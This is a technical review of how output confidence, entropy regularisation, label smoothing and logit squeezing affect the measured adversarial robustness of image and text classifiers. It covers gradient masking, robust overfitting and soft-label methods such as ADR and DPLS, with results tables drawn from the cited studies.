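$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\gamma)\log p_y + \gamma D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \gamma\log C$$

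The constants do not affect training, so both methods penalise the KL divergence between the output and the uniform distribution, but with the arguments in opposite order. $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ weights each class by the model's predicted probability and never exceeds $\log C$, whereas $D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ weights all classes equally and grows without limit as any one probability approaches zero. The table shows the difference for ten classes.

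| Prediction | $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, entropy maximisation | $D_{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0.9999 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 2.30 | 7.96 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes, zero elsewhere | 1.61 | infinite |

The gradients also differ when a prediction is almost certain: label smoothing pushes the true logit down with a gradient of magnitude about $\gamma$, while the gradient from the entropy term approaches zero.

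Entropy regularisation and label smoothing can have the same optimum at moderate confidence. With $\lambda = 2$ and ten classes, the entropy loss on a single noise-free image is lowest at a confidence of 0.33. Jin and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.74$ for label smoothing to match it. At that confidence, the entropy is 2.10 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30, and the true class's logit is 1.5 higher than the others. Logit squeezing with a weight of 0.5 also has its optimum at a gap of about 1.5. These settings are extreme compared with ordinary label smoothing of 10%, which has its optimum at a confidence of 0.91.

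No finite logits minimise cross-entropy alone, but Kanai and colleagues prove that label smoothing and logit squeezing make the optimal logits finite. They suggest that this might stop the output from changing drastically under small perturbations.

### The argument for replacement

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, made the most explicit case. They start from an estimate of the smallest per-pixel change that moves an input from its true class $y$ to another class $k$:

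$$\varepsilon_k \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The estimate uses the worst-case formula for linear classifiers, with the network's gradients at the input in place of the weight vectors. The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimate predicted that 55.0% of images would survive an attack, and 56.2% survived a one-step attack. On MNIST, it predicted 56.7%, but the measured rate was 95.3%.

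Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap but shrinks the gradient difference by much more, so the ratio of the gap to the gradient difference rises. They attribute the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, because a model that makes more mistakes under attack reaches a lower loss by making less confident predictions. They then asked whether a regulariser that shrinks the gaps directly would also reduce the gradients.

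A regulariser improves robustness only if it shrinks the gradient difference by a larger factor than the gap, and the losses above do not require this. Raising the softmax temperature, for example, divides both by the same number and leaves robustness unchanged.

Shafahi and colleagues' own experiments confirm the problem. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, label smoothing alone left 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD at all three strengths they tried. Logit squeezing alone also left 0%. Label smoothing made the gradients smaller, but in their measurements the logit gap also collapsed, which completely offset the benefit.

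Adding random Gaussian noise to the training images gave 11% accuracy on MNIST under the same attack, and combining the noise with mild label smoothing gave 77%. The best combination reached 83.6%, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combinations appeared to do better than adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255, with the noise level on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

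| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | 20-step PGD on cross-entropy | 20-step PGD on the logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing of 0.95, noise of 30 | 90.7 | 53.9 | 40.7 |
| Logit squeezing, noise of 20 | 92.7 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Logit squeezing, noise of 30 | 90.5 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 |

The regularisers were attractive partly because they needed less computation than adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues estimated that 80,000 steps of adversarial training took as much computation as 640,000 steps with either regulariser.

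Switching the attack from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered the label-smoothed network's accuracy by 13 points but barely changed the adversarially trained network's. The cross-entropy attack evidently missed many of the label-smoothed network's adversarial examples.

Accuracy also fell as the number of attack steps increased. For logit squeezing with a noise level of 30, accuracy under the margin attack was 49.7% at 20 steps, 45.3% at 40, 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less robust to such strong attacks than the adversarially trained one. They still prefer their network for its clean accuracy, training speed and results against one-step attacks and attacks transferred from another network.

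They also checked that accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation is large enough, as it must if the attack works. It did, but slowly. At a budget of 50/255, the network still classified 14.5% of images correctly under a 30-step attack. By comparison, Jin and colleagues' smaller, adversarially trained network fell to 10.3% at 16/255 under a 40-step attack. The slow decline suggests that the attack was missing perturbations that would fool the network.

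Logit squeezing with noise did best on CIFAR-100, with 30.9% accuracy under 20-step attacks and 26.0% under 200-step attacks. The adversarially trained network that Shafahi and colleagues compared it with scored 16.5% under 200-step attacks, but they had trained that network with only two-step attacks. For this dataset, they also report only attacks on the cross-entropy. The accuracy with logit squeezing is still higher than the 19.6% that Jin and colleagues measured for a smaller network trained with seven-step attacks, so some of the robustness may be real. But neither regulariser worked without noise on MNIST, so the CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about the effect of lower confidence alone.

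### Label smoothing against 1,000 steps

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, tested label smoothing without noise. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images with smoothed labels and compared it with one trained only on PGD examples. The perturbation budget was 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
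|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 86.9 | 75.8 |
| One step | 6.1 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0 | 34.4 | 45.3 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0 | 7.2 | 45.2 |
| SPSA | 0.0 | 8.9 | 45.4 |

Against a ten-step PGD attack, label smoothing was within five points of adversarial training, and it was eleven points better on clean images. Against a 1,000-step attack, label smoothing lost most of its robustness, while adversarial training lost almost none. Summers and Dinneen also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many nearby points, using 1,000 images to save time. The results were nearly the same as for the 1,000-step PGD attack.

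Accuracy under the one-step attack was especially misleading. A smoothing strength of 0.01, which lowers the target for the true class from 1 to 0.99, raised it from 6.1% to 38.3%. Training on blends of two images with blended labels raised it to 30.8%, but ten steps of PGD still reduced accuracy to zero.

Even against short attacks, the benefit of label smoothing did not carry over to other datasets. Under ten-step PGD, label smoothing scored 0.9% on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on SVHN, compared with 23.9% and 39.6% for adversarial training.

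The network trained with label smoothing learned outputs nearly as flat as its targets. With a smoothing strength of 0.75, the targets are 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each other class, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.1. Summers and Dinneen measured a logit range of about 1.2, down from 20 without smoothing. Label smoothing therefore lowered confidence, but this was not enough to make the network robust.

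### Entropy maximisation against longer attacks

Jin and colleagues compared the regularisers under the same protocol, using the extreme settings described above. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked each image from five random starting points. The table shows accuracy in percent at 8/255. For the last column, they computed the perturbations on a different network, which was an ordinary one for the first three rows and an adversarially trained one for the last row.

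| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Transferred PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 7.6 |
| Entropy maximisation | 94.7 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Label smoothing | 95.2 | 46.1 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 48.9 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 63.9 |

Each step moved a pixel by a tenth of the budget, so ten steps were barely enough to reach the edge of the permitted range. The ten-step attack was therefore weak against every network, but the adversarially trained network lost only six points of accuracy when the number of steps rose to forty. The network trained with entropy maximisation lost 32 points, and the one trained with label smoothing lost 40. The accuracy of ADP, an ensemble method that includes an entropy term, fell from 21.4% to 1.9%.

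At half the budget, the regularised models retained some accuracy under the longer attack, with 21.1% for entropy maximisation and 24.6% for label smoothing, compared with 67.5% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at that budget was about 1% with either regulariser.

### What the transferred attack reveals

The last column of the table shows gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a network can do everything an attacker without access can, including reusing perturbations computed on an unrelated network. A full-access attack that works properly should therefore leave no more correct predictions than a transferred one. For entropy maximisation, the full-access attack left 37.5% of predictions correct, compared with 13.3% for the transferred attack. At least 24% of the test images must have been classified correctly under the full-access attack but misclassified under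 the transferred one. For label smoothing, the figure is at least 36%.

Jin and colleagues confirmed this with random search, which uses no gradients. From 1,000 test images, they took those that had survived PGD and tried 10,000 random perturbations on each. The search found adversarial examples for 70 of the 487 surviving images under label smoothing, 20 of the 368 under entropy maximisation, and none of the 493 under adversarial training. Random perturbation is normally a very poor attack on images, so any success where PGD failed is a bad sign.

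Comparing transferred and direct attacks can prove masking but cannot rule it out, because a transferred attack can be weak for other reasons, such as a poor match between the two networks. Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network had 67.3% accuracy under transferred ten-step attacks and 41.7% under direct ones. Accuracy is normally lower under direct attacks, yet a later attack with 1,000 steps showed that the 41.7% was far too high.

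### How extreme outputs disturb an attack

The cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,\bigl(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\bigr)$$

Each wrong class contributes a direction to the gradient, weighted by its probability. When the network is extremely confident in the right class, all the weights are close to zero, which is how the gradient vanished in Croce and Hein's example. When the output is nearly uniform, the weights are nearly equal, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, including ones it has no chance of reaching. Pushing towards the most likely wrong class would work better. An attack on the logit margin avoids both problems, which may be why it did so much better against Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed network.

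However, the margin attack did no better than the cross-entropy attack against Jin and colleagues' entropy-maximised network. After 40 steps, accuracy was 6.7% under the margin attack and 5.0% under the cross-entropy attack. The main obstacle was probably the shape of the loss around each image. Jin and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images, two of which sat in a small pit where a short attack can get stuck.

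Jin and colleagues also measured how well the gradient predicts the change in the logits under an attack. The prediction error was four to five times the size of the predicted change for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and 53 times for the entropy-maximised network. With an error that large, the gradient is of little use except very close to the input where it was computed, so an attack has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

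Text attacks that do not use gradients face a similar difficulty. A typical one tries replacing words and keeps the replacements that most reduce the probability of the true class. When every replacement leaves that probability almost unchanged, the attack cannot use it to identify useful replacements.

### Re-evaluations of logit pairing and squeezing

Logit squeezing originated in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). That paper's main method trains on adversarial examples and penalises the squared difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. Summers and Dinneen point out that the network can also reduce this penalty just by shrinking its logits, because multiplying them all by a factor $a$ multiplies the penalty by $a^2$. In their experiments, logit pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.3 to 4.0.

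Later attacks undermined both methods. According to Summers and Dinneen, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye found in 2018 that logit pairing on ImageNet was not robust to direct attacks with many steps. Summers and Dinneen found that it withstood 1,000-step PGD better on CIFAR-10, where it kept a three-point lead over plain adversarial training. But the SPSA attack reduced the lead to 0.7 points, and they concluded that pairing probably masks gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD do not detect.

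Kanai and colleagues report that Mosbach and colleagues examined the loss surface for logit squeezing in 2018 and concluded that the method seems mostly to mask gradients. A slight improvement remained under attacks that use no gradients.

### Penalising entropy instead

An entropy term with the opposite sign can mislead in the same way. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, added a multiple of the entropy to the loss:

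$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda H(p)$$

Entropy regularisation penalises uncertain outputs, which pushes confidence up. Researchers arrived at it by studying the gap between the two largest logits. Across many networks and datasets, they found that a steady share of inputs had gaps close to zero, so even tiny perturbations could change some predictions. For small perturbation budgets, the share of predictions lost to an attack grew roughly in proportion to the budget. They inferred that widening the gaps would reduce the number of predictions an attack could change.

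With $\lambda = 4.5$ on MNIST, the gaps widened as intended and accuracy under direct attacks rose, with or without adversarial training. With $\lambda = 3$, a large CIFAR-10 network became more accurate under a one-step attack and kept its clean accuracy of 94%. But Cubuk and colleagues found no significant improvement against transferred attacks, and they turned to searching for better network architectures instead.

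Gradient masking would produce an improvement under direct attacks that disappears under transferred ones. The loss makes masking likely because, as a correct prediction approaches certainty, both terms of the loss fall and the gradient available to an attacker vanishes.

Cubuk and colleagues' method lowered entropy and was meant to increase the numerator of the ratio that Shafahi and colleagues later used. Shafahi and colleagues' method raised entropy and was meant to reduce the denominator by reducing the numerator. Both methods appeared to work against short or direct attacks.

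### The same classifier at different temperatures

In their film-review experiment, Raina and colleagues changed only the temperature, not the training, and true robustness stayed the same. They ran three attacks that replace words (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) and one that changes characters (DeepWordBug). Mean confidence was 99.98% for the overconfident version and 50.00007% for the underconfident one.

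| Accuracy under attack (%) | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, after calibration | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Underconfident | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, after calibration | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Underconfident, after temperature search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

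Extreme confidence made the classifier look about three times as robust under three of the four attacks. Extreme uncertainty had a smaller effect, making it look at most 1.6 times as robust.

An attacker can undo the illusion by finding adversarial examples on a copy of the model with a better temperature and then using them on the original. Raina and colleagues chose that temperature either by ordinary calibration on held-out text or by searching for the value at which a trial attack did the most damage. The search worked for all four attacks, even though the trial used only DeepWordBug.

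Calibration almost completely removed the overconfident version's apparent gain but had no effect on the underconfident version's. Raina and colleagues suggest that the optimiser struggles because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The model's mean confidence of 50.00007% supports this explanation. It implies a typical logit gap of about three millionths, so the correcting temperature is on the order of a millionth, far smaller than the optimiser's learning rate of 0.01. An evaluator who calibrates a very underconfident model therefore needs to check that the calibration worked.

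Danskin descent adversarial training, a published method, had the same problem because its normalised gradients drive confidence to nearly 100%. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9% after calibration.

Raina and colleagues obtained a robustness gain that remained after calibration by training with a high temperature. Dividing the logits by 200 flattens the probabilities, and the network compensates by pushing its logits further apart. Without any adversarial examples, this raised calibrated accuracy from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug and from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Unlike a temperature applied after training, a high training temperature changes what the network learns, but they leave open why this helps.

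### Entropy as a cause of robustness

Forcing a network's outputs to be flat does not necessarily make it robust. Kanai and colleagues tested this by passing the network's raw scores $v$ through a hyperbolic tangent and using $c\tanh(v)$ as the logits, which keeps every logit between $-c$ and $c$. The cross-entropy still falls as $v$ grows, so the raw scores can become very large. Networks with small logits but large raw scores remained vulnerable to 100-step PGD, even at a budget of 4/255.

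Their alternative, the bounded logit function, rises to about 1.2 near $v = 2.4$ and then declines towards 1:

$$g(v) = 2\bigl[v\,\sigma(v) + \sigma(v) - v\,\sigma(v)^2\bigr] - 1$$

The best value of $v$ is now finite, so the scores stay small as well. A fixed constant multiplies $g(v)$ to set the scale of the logits. When this constant was learned instead, it grew during training and the improvement in robustness disappeared.

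Kanai and colleagues then used SPSA and Square Attack to test this function and the other regularisers, all without adversarial training. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, SPSA | ResNet-18, Square Attack | WideResNet, SPSA | WideResNet, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
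| Logit squeezing | 23.5 | 20.1 | 42.1 | 30.2 |
| Label smoothing | 24.9 | 27.6 | 16.3 | 38.4 |
| Bounded logit function | 23.4 | 31.7 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| Adversarial training | 56.6 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 59.7 |

Kanai and colleagues conclude that constraining the logits does more than mask gradients, and the contrast with ordinary training supports this. But the figures favour the regularisers, because the strength of each one was tuned separately for each attack, so a single network might not reach both scores in its row. Square Attack is also only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and running the full set can only lower the result. Jin and colleagues' results suggest how much lower it could go. On the same architecture, their 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 5.0% for entropy maximisation and 6.3% for label smoothing.

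Any real gain must come from a better ratio of logit gap to sensitivity. Jin and colleagues measured this ratio with Euclidean gradients on 2,000 test images. Its average was 0.19 for ordinary training, 0.64 for adversarial training and 2.81 for entropy maximisation. The entropy-maximised network was less robust than the adversarially trained one despite its much higher ratio. Under 20-step PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 59.1% for adversarial training.

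Averaging each image's ratio of gap to gradient size hides the problem. Dividing the average gap by the average gradient size instead gives 0.38 for entropy maximisation and 0.57 for adversarial training, which ranks them in the same order as their accuracy. The much larger average ratio of 2.81 must come from images where the gradient is almost zero, and the gradient predicts this network's behaviour poorly anyway.

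Chiron and colleagues' network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a mean confidence of 40%, close to the 33% that Jin and colleagues' entropy loss favours. At the same Euclidean budget, it kept nearly three times the accuracy of the entropy-maximised network, even under a stronger attack. Low confidence accompanied robustness when it came from limiting the network's sensitivity. But robustness did not require low confidence, since Chiron and colleagues' PGD-trained network was more robust still and had high confidence.

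## Entropy regularisation combined with adversarial training

Adding an entropy or label-smoothing term to adversarial training can improve robustness modestly, and some of the gain survives attacks that defeat the same terms used alone. This is surprising because adversarial training usually raises entropy already. The extra term probably helps because the adversarial loss still pushes the network towards certainty on every training image, which late in training leads it to memorise the hardest ones. Softer targets reduce that pressure, and they help most when the amount of softening depends on the image. This suggests that the distribution of entropy across images matters more than the total amount.

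### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, and its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 108. The later decline was worse with a perturbation budget of 8/255 during training than with 2/255.

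The loss of robustness can be large. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2024), AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.8% at the best checkpoint of a run to 43.2% at the last, while clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.8%. Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint, avoids most of this loss. Any method tested only at the end of training may therefore get credit for a gain that early stopping would also have given.

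Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced the decline in robust test accuracy to a minority of the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the network began to fit the hardest 10,000 images under attack, while its accuracy on the easiest 10,000 hardly changed. Its robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time.

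The network fits these hard images by memorising them. When the training set included the hardest 5,000 images, the network classified nearly all of them correctly under attack. When Lee and colleagues left them out, it classified none of them correctly, although it still did well on easy images left out of training. Giving the hardest 5,000 random labels barely changed final robust accuracy on test images (from 46.1% to 45.7%), and removing them raised it to 48.8%.

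### Confidence during a training run

Studies of robust overfitting mostly plot accuracy and loss, so changes in confidence have to be inferred. If the average cross-entropy on attacked training images is $\ell$, the geometric mean of the true class's probability is $e^{-\ell}$, which is 0.61 for a loss of 0.5 and 0.90 for a loss of 0.1. Confidence in the correct label must therefore rise on these images as the training loss falls. It must also rise on clean training images, because the clean loss is no larger than the worst-case loss.

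Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the output probabilities and the one-hot label, which is close to a measure of confidence. After the learning rate drop, this distance was small for easy training images at every budget, but it grew markedly with the budget for hard ones. Adversarial training therefore adds uncertainty on the training set mainly for the hard images, which the network goes on to memorise.

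The effect on test images is less certain. In the noise-free linear example, the weight never stops growing, so confidence rises on new inputs too, including those the classifier gets wrong. A deep network that memorises individual images could instead become confident only near those images. Falling test accuracy does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The same linear example shows how a softer target changes the end point. Suppose label smoothing lowers the target for the true class to 0.95 and the attack, with a budget of 0.5, lowers the margin as before. The loss is now lowest when confidence on the attacked input is exactly 0.95, so the weight stops at

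$$w = \frac{\log(0.95/0.05)}{1-0.5} = 5.9$$

and clean confidence stops at 0.997. Smoothing removes the incentive to increase the logits further. In this example that has no effect on accuracy, because every positive weight classifies all the data correctly. In a deep network, the same incentive may be what drives memorisation.

### Entropy maximisation with adversarial training

Jin and colleagues added entropy maximisation and label smoothing to adversarial training, using the same extreme settings as in their experiments without adversarial training. They again trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy under 40-step attacks that maximise either the cross-entropy or the logit margin of the wrong class.

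| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Margin, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, 16/255 | Margin, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.5 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| With entropy maximisation | 87.9 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 19.6 | 17.8 |
| With label smoothing | 88.3 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 15.3 | 14.5 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, entropy maximisation raised accuracy by 2.9 points against the cross-entropy attack but by only 0.9 against the margin attack. Higher clean accuracy accounts for almost all of the 0.9-point gain, because the margin attack left 50.5% of the adversarially trained network's correct clean predictions intact and 50.7% of the entropy-regularised network's. At twice the budget, the share of correct predictions that survived rose from 12% to 20% with entropy regularisation, so higher clean accuracy does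 not explain the whole improvement.

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.5%. Accuracy at 8/255 rose by 6.5 points under the cross-entropy attack and by 2.8 points under the margin attack. A cross-entropy attack is evidently less effective against flat outputs even after adversarial training, so using it alone exaggerates the benefit.

The remaining gain does not appear to come from gradient masking. Accuracy fell to zero when the allowed perturbation was large enough, transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones, and a search of 10,000 random perturbations per image found no adversarial example that PGD had missed. Jin and colleagues also attacked the network using smoothed labels, with the amount of smoothing chosen to do the most damage. This made the attack stronger, but at 16/255 the network still beat plain adversarial training by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and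 about 4 on CIFAR-100.

The lack of early stopping is a bigger problem for the comparison. Jin and colleagues trained every network for the full 120 epochs, so plain adversarial training probably suffered from robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues' network lost 5.6 points between its best and last checkpoints, almost twice the largest gain from entropy maximisation at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The extra entropy may therefore have reduced some of the overfitting that early stopping would have prevented. It would still be useful in that case, but might not improve training that already uses early stopping.

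### Smaller gradients

Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to input gradients shrinking about tenfold. Dividing the logits by 10 would shrink them equally without changing any decision, so the ratio of margin to gradient size, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary, is again the better measure. It can be checked using their measurements on 2,000 test images.

| | Adversarial training | With entropy maximisation | Change |
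|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 6.12 | 1.12 | 5.5 times smaller |
| Average gradient size | 10.69 | 0.84 | 12.7 times smaller |
| Average margin divided by average gradient size | 0.57 | 1.33 | 2.3 times larger |
| Average of each image's ratio | 0.64 | 2.99 | 4.7 times larger |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD, Euclidean budget 0.5 (%) | 59.1 | 61.4 | 2.3 points higher |

Much of the shrinkage is therefore a change of logit scale. The remaining ratio is 2.3 or 4.7 times larger, depending on the averaging method, which is far too large an increase to match the change in accuracy. Doubling every image's distance from the decision boundary would have the same effect as halving the attack budget. For the plain adversarially trained network, halving the per-pixel budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised accuracy from 43.0% to 67.5%. Entropy maximisation raised accuracy by only two or three percentage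 points, so it cannot have doubled the distances.

The entropy term may inflate the ratio of the logit gap to its slope. It pushes the gap towards a particular size, about 1.5 with the settings used, so the output can level off there. Suppose the gap at distance $d$ from the boundary is $1.5\tanh(d)$. The ratio is then $\tfrac12\sinh(2d)$, which is 1.8 at a distance of 1 and 13.6 at a distance of 2. The gradient nearly vanishes where the output is level, so it is a poor guide to the distance from the boundary.

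Jin and colleagues' data are more informative about why entropy maximisation fails alone but works better with adversarial training. With entropy maximisation alone, the gradient's prediction error was 53 times the predicted change. In the combined network it was only 5.4 times, close to the 4.6 for adversarial training alone. Training on attacked images evidently prevents most of the irregularity that hides adversarial examples from a short attack. The ratio also correlated much more strongly with the size of the perturbation each image could withstand in the combined network (0.81) than in the network trained with entropy maximisation alone (0.48).

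### Targets from the network's own predictions

Entropy maximisation and label smoothing treat every image alike. A clear photograph of a ship gets the same push towards uncertainty as a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. Wu and colleagues propose annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), which builds a separate soft target for each image from the network's own predictions:

1. Keep a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the trained network's weights.
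2. Compute the teacher's probabilities for the clean image at a temperature that starts high and falls during training. Early targets are then nearly uniform, and later ones show which classes the teacher finds similar.
3. Mix these probabilities with the one-hot label. On CIFAR, the teacher's share rises from 0.7 to 0.95 over the run.
4. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, reduce its share by the gap between that class's probability and the true class's.
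5. Use the mixed target in place of the label, both for the attack and for training.

Step 4 ensures that the true class has the highest target probability. Suppose the teacher's share of the target is 0.9, and the teacher assigns 0.5 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the true class. Without the correction, the target would be 0.45 for the wrong class and 0.37 for the true one. Reducing the share to 0.7 changes these to 0.35 and 0.51.

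The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in percent for an 18-layer ResNet at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Best checkpoint | Best, with ADR | Last checkpoint | Last, with ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 48.8 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.1 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 25.0 | 26.9 | 19.7 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.7 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
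| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 18.1 | 19.5 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

ADR helped in every row, and clean accuracy at the best checkpoint stayed about the same or rose. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gain was 4.0 points at the last checkpoint but 1.6 at the best one. More than half of the benefit at the end of training therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping would have prevented anyway.

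Wu and colleagues justify soft targets partly by describing robust models as well calibrated. They cite Grabinski and colleagues, who found that such models are less confident in their errors. Low confidence on errors does not imply good calibration, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence for ADR. These results do not show how much of the gain comes from higher entropy, because the soft targets also carry information about which classes resemble each other.

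### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues explain why that information might matter. Some features help to identify more than one class. Wheels, for example, are evidence for an automobile or a truck and against a frog. With a one-hot label, relying on wheels also adds to the loss, because they raise the truck logit on every picture of an automobile. While the loss is large, the feature helps more than it hurts. Once the loss is small, the network can lower it further by dropping shared features and relying on ones specific to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof. It then has fewer features left to use when an attack disturbs some of them.

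To measure this, Wei and colleagues split each logit into contributions from the features in the network's last layer:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, g_j(x)$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $W_{ij}$ its weight for class $i$. Averaging the contributions over attacked test images of class $i$ gives one vector $A_i$ per class. Their score adds up the positive cosine similarities between the vectors of different classes:

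$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j} \max\bigl(0, \cos(A_i, A_j)\bigr)$$

A high score means different classes rely on the same features. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every cosine unchanged, so the score does not simply measure confidence.

The score rose until the network reached its best robust accuracy, then fell during robust overfitting. In a network trained with knowledge distillation, where a teacher's probabilities soften the labels, the best and last checkpoints had similar scores. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. They also found the same pattern across several architectures and datasets. But the evidence is mostly correlational. Memorisation could lower both the score and robust accuracy, and Wei and colleagues expect the network to memorise images while it drops shared features.

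Their account implies that soft labels should work best when they give similar classes more probability. When the picture shows an automobile, uniform smoothing gives "frog" as much probability as "truck". This reduces the penalty for using wheels as a feature, but it doesn't favour trucks, which also have wheels.

### More smoothing for harder images

Lee and colleagues found a way to improve on uniform smoothing without any information about which classes are similar. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs and rescales the counts to a difficulty $s$ between 0 and 1. The target for the true class then becomes

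$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps a target of 1 and the hardest gets 0.5.

They compared DPLS with uniform smoothing, with removing the hardest 10% of images, and with giving hard images less weight in the loss while keeping one-hot labels. They used a WideResNet-28-10 and attacked it with adaptive auto attack (A³), which was designed to test robustness efficiently and reliably. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent at a budget of 8/255.

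| Change to training | Clean, plain | A³, plain | Clean, TRADES | A³, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 51.8 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Remove the hardest images | 86.4 | 52.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 |
| Uniform smoothing | 87.0 | 52.0 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
| Less weight on hard images | 86.1 | 53.2 | 84.6 | 54.9 |
| DPLS | 87.1 | 54.0 | 85.4 | 55.2 |

Uniform smoothing had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while DPLS raised it by 2.2 percentage points with plain adversarial training and 1.1 with TRADES. Across four datasets and the two training losses, DPLS improved accuracy under the A³ attack in all eight cases, while uniform smoothing reduced it in four. Lee and colleagues therefore consider uniform smoothing inadequate for hard images. In a separate test, robust accuracy rose when only the hardest images were smoothed and fell when only the easiest were.

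Adding DPLS to plain adversarial training also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, from 61.1% to 62.1%. The gains were smaller when DPLS was added to stronger methods. For example, it raised the accuracy of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation by 0.6 points under the A³ attack.

On SVHN, adding DPLS to plain adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 76.5%, but under the stronger A³ attack, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD results resemble the effects of gradient masking, so label smoothing can inflate robustness estimates from weaker attacks even when the network trains on adversarial examples.

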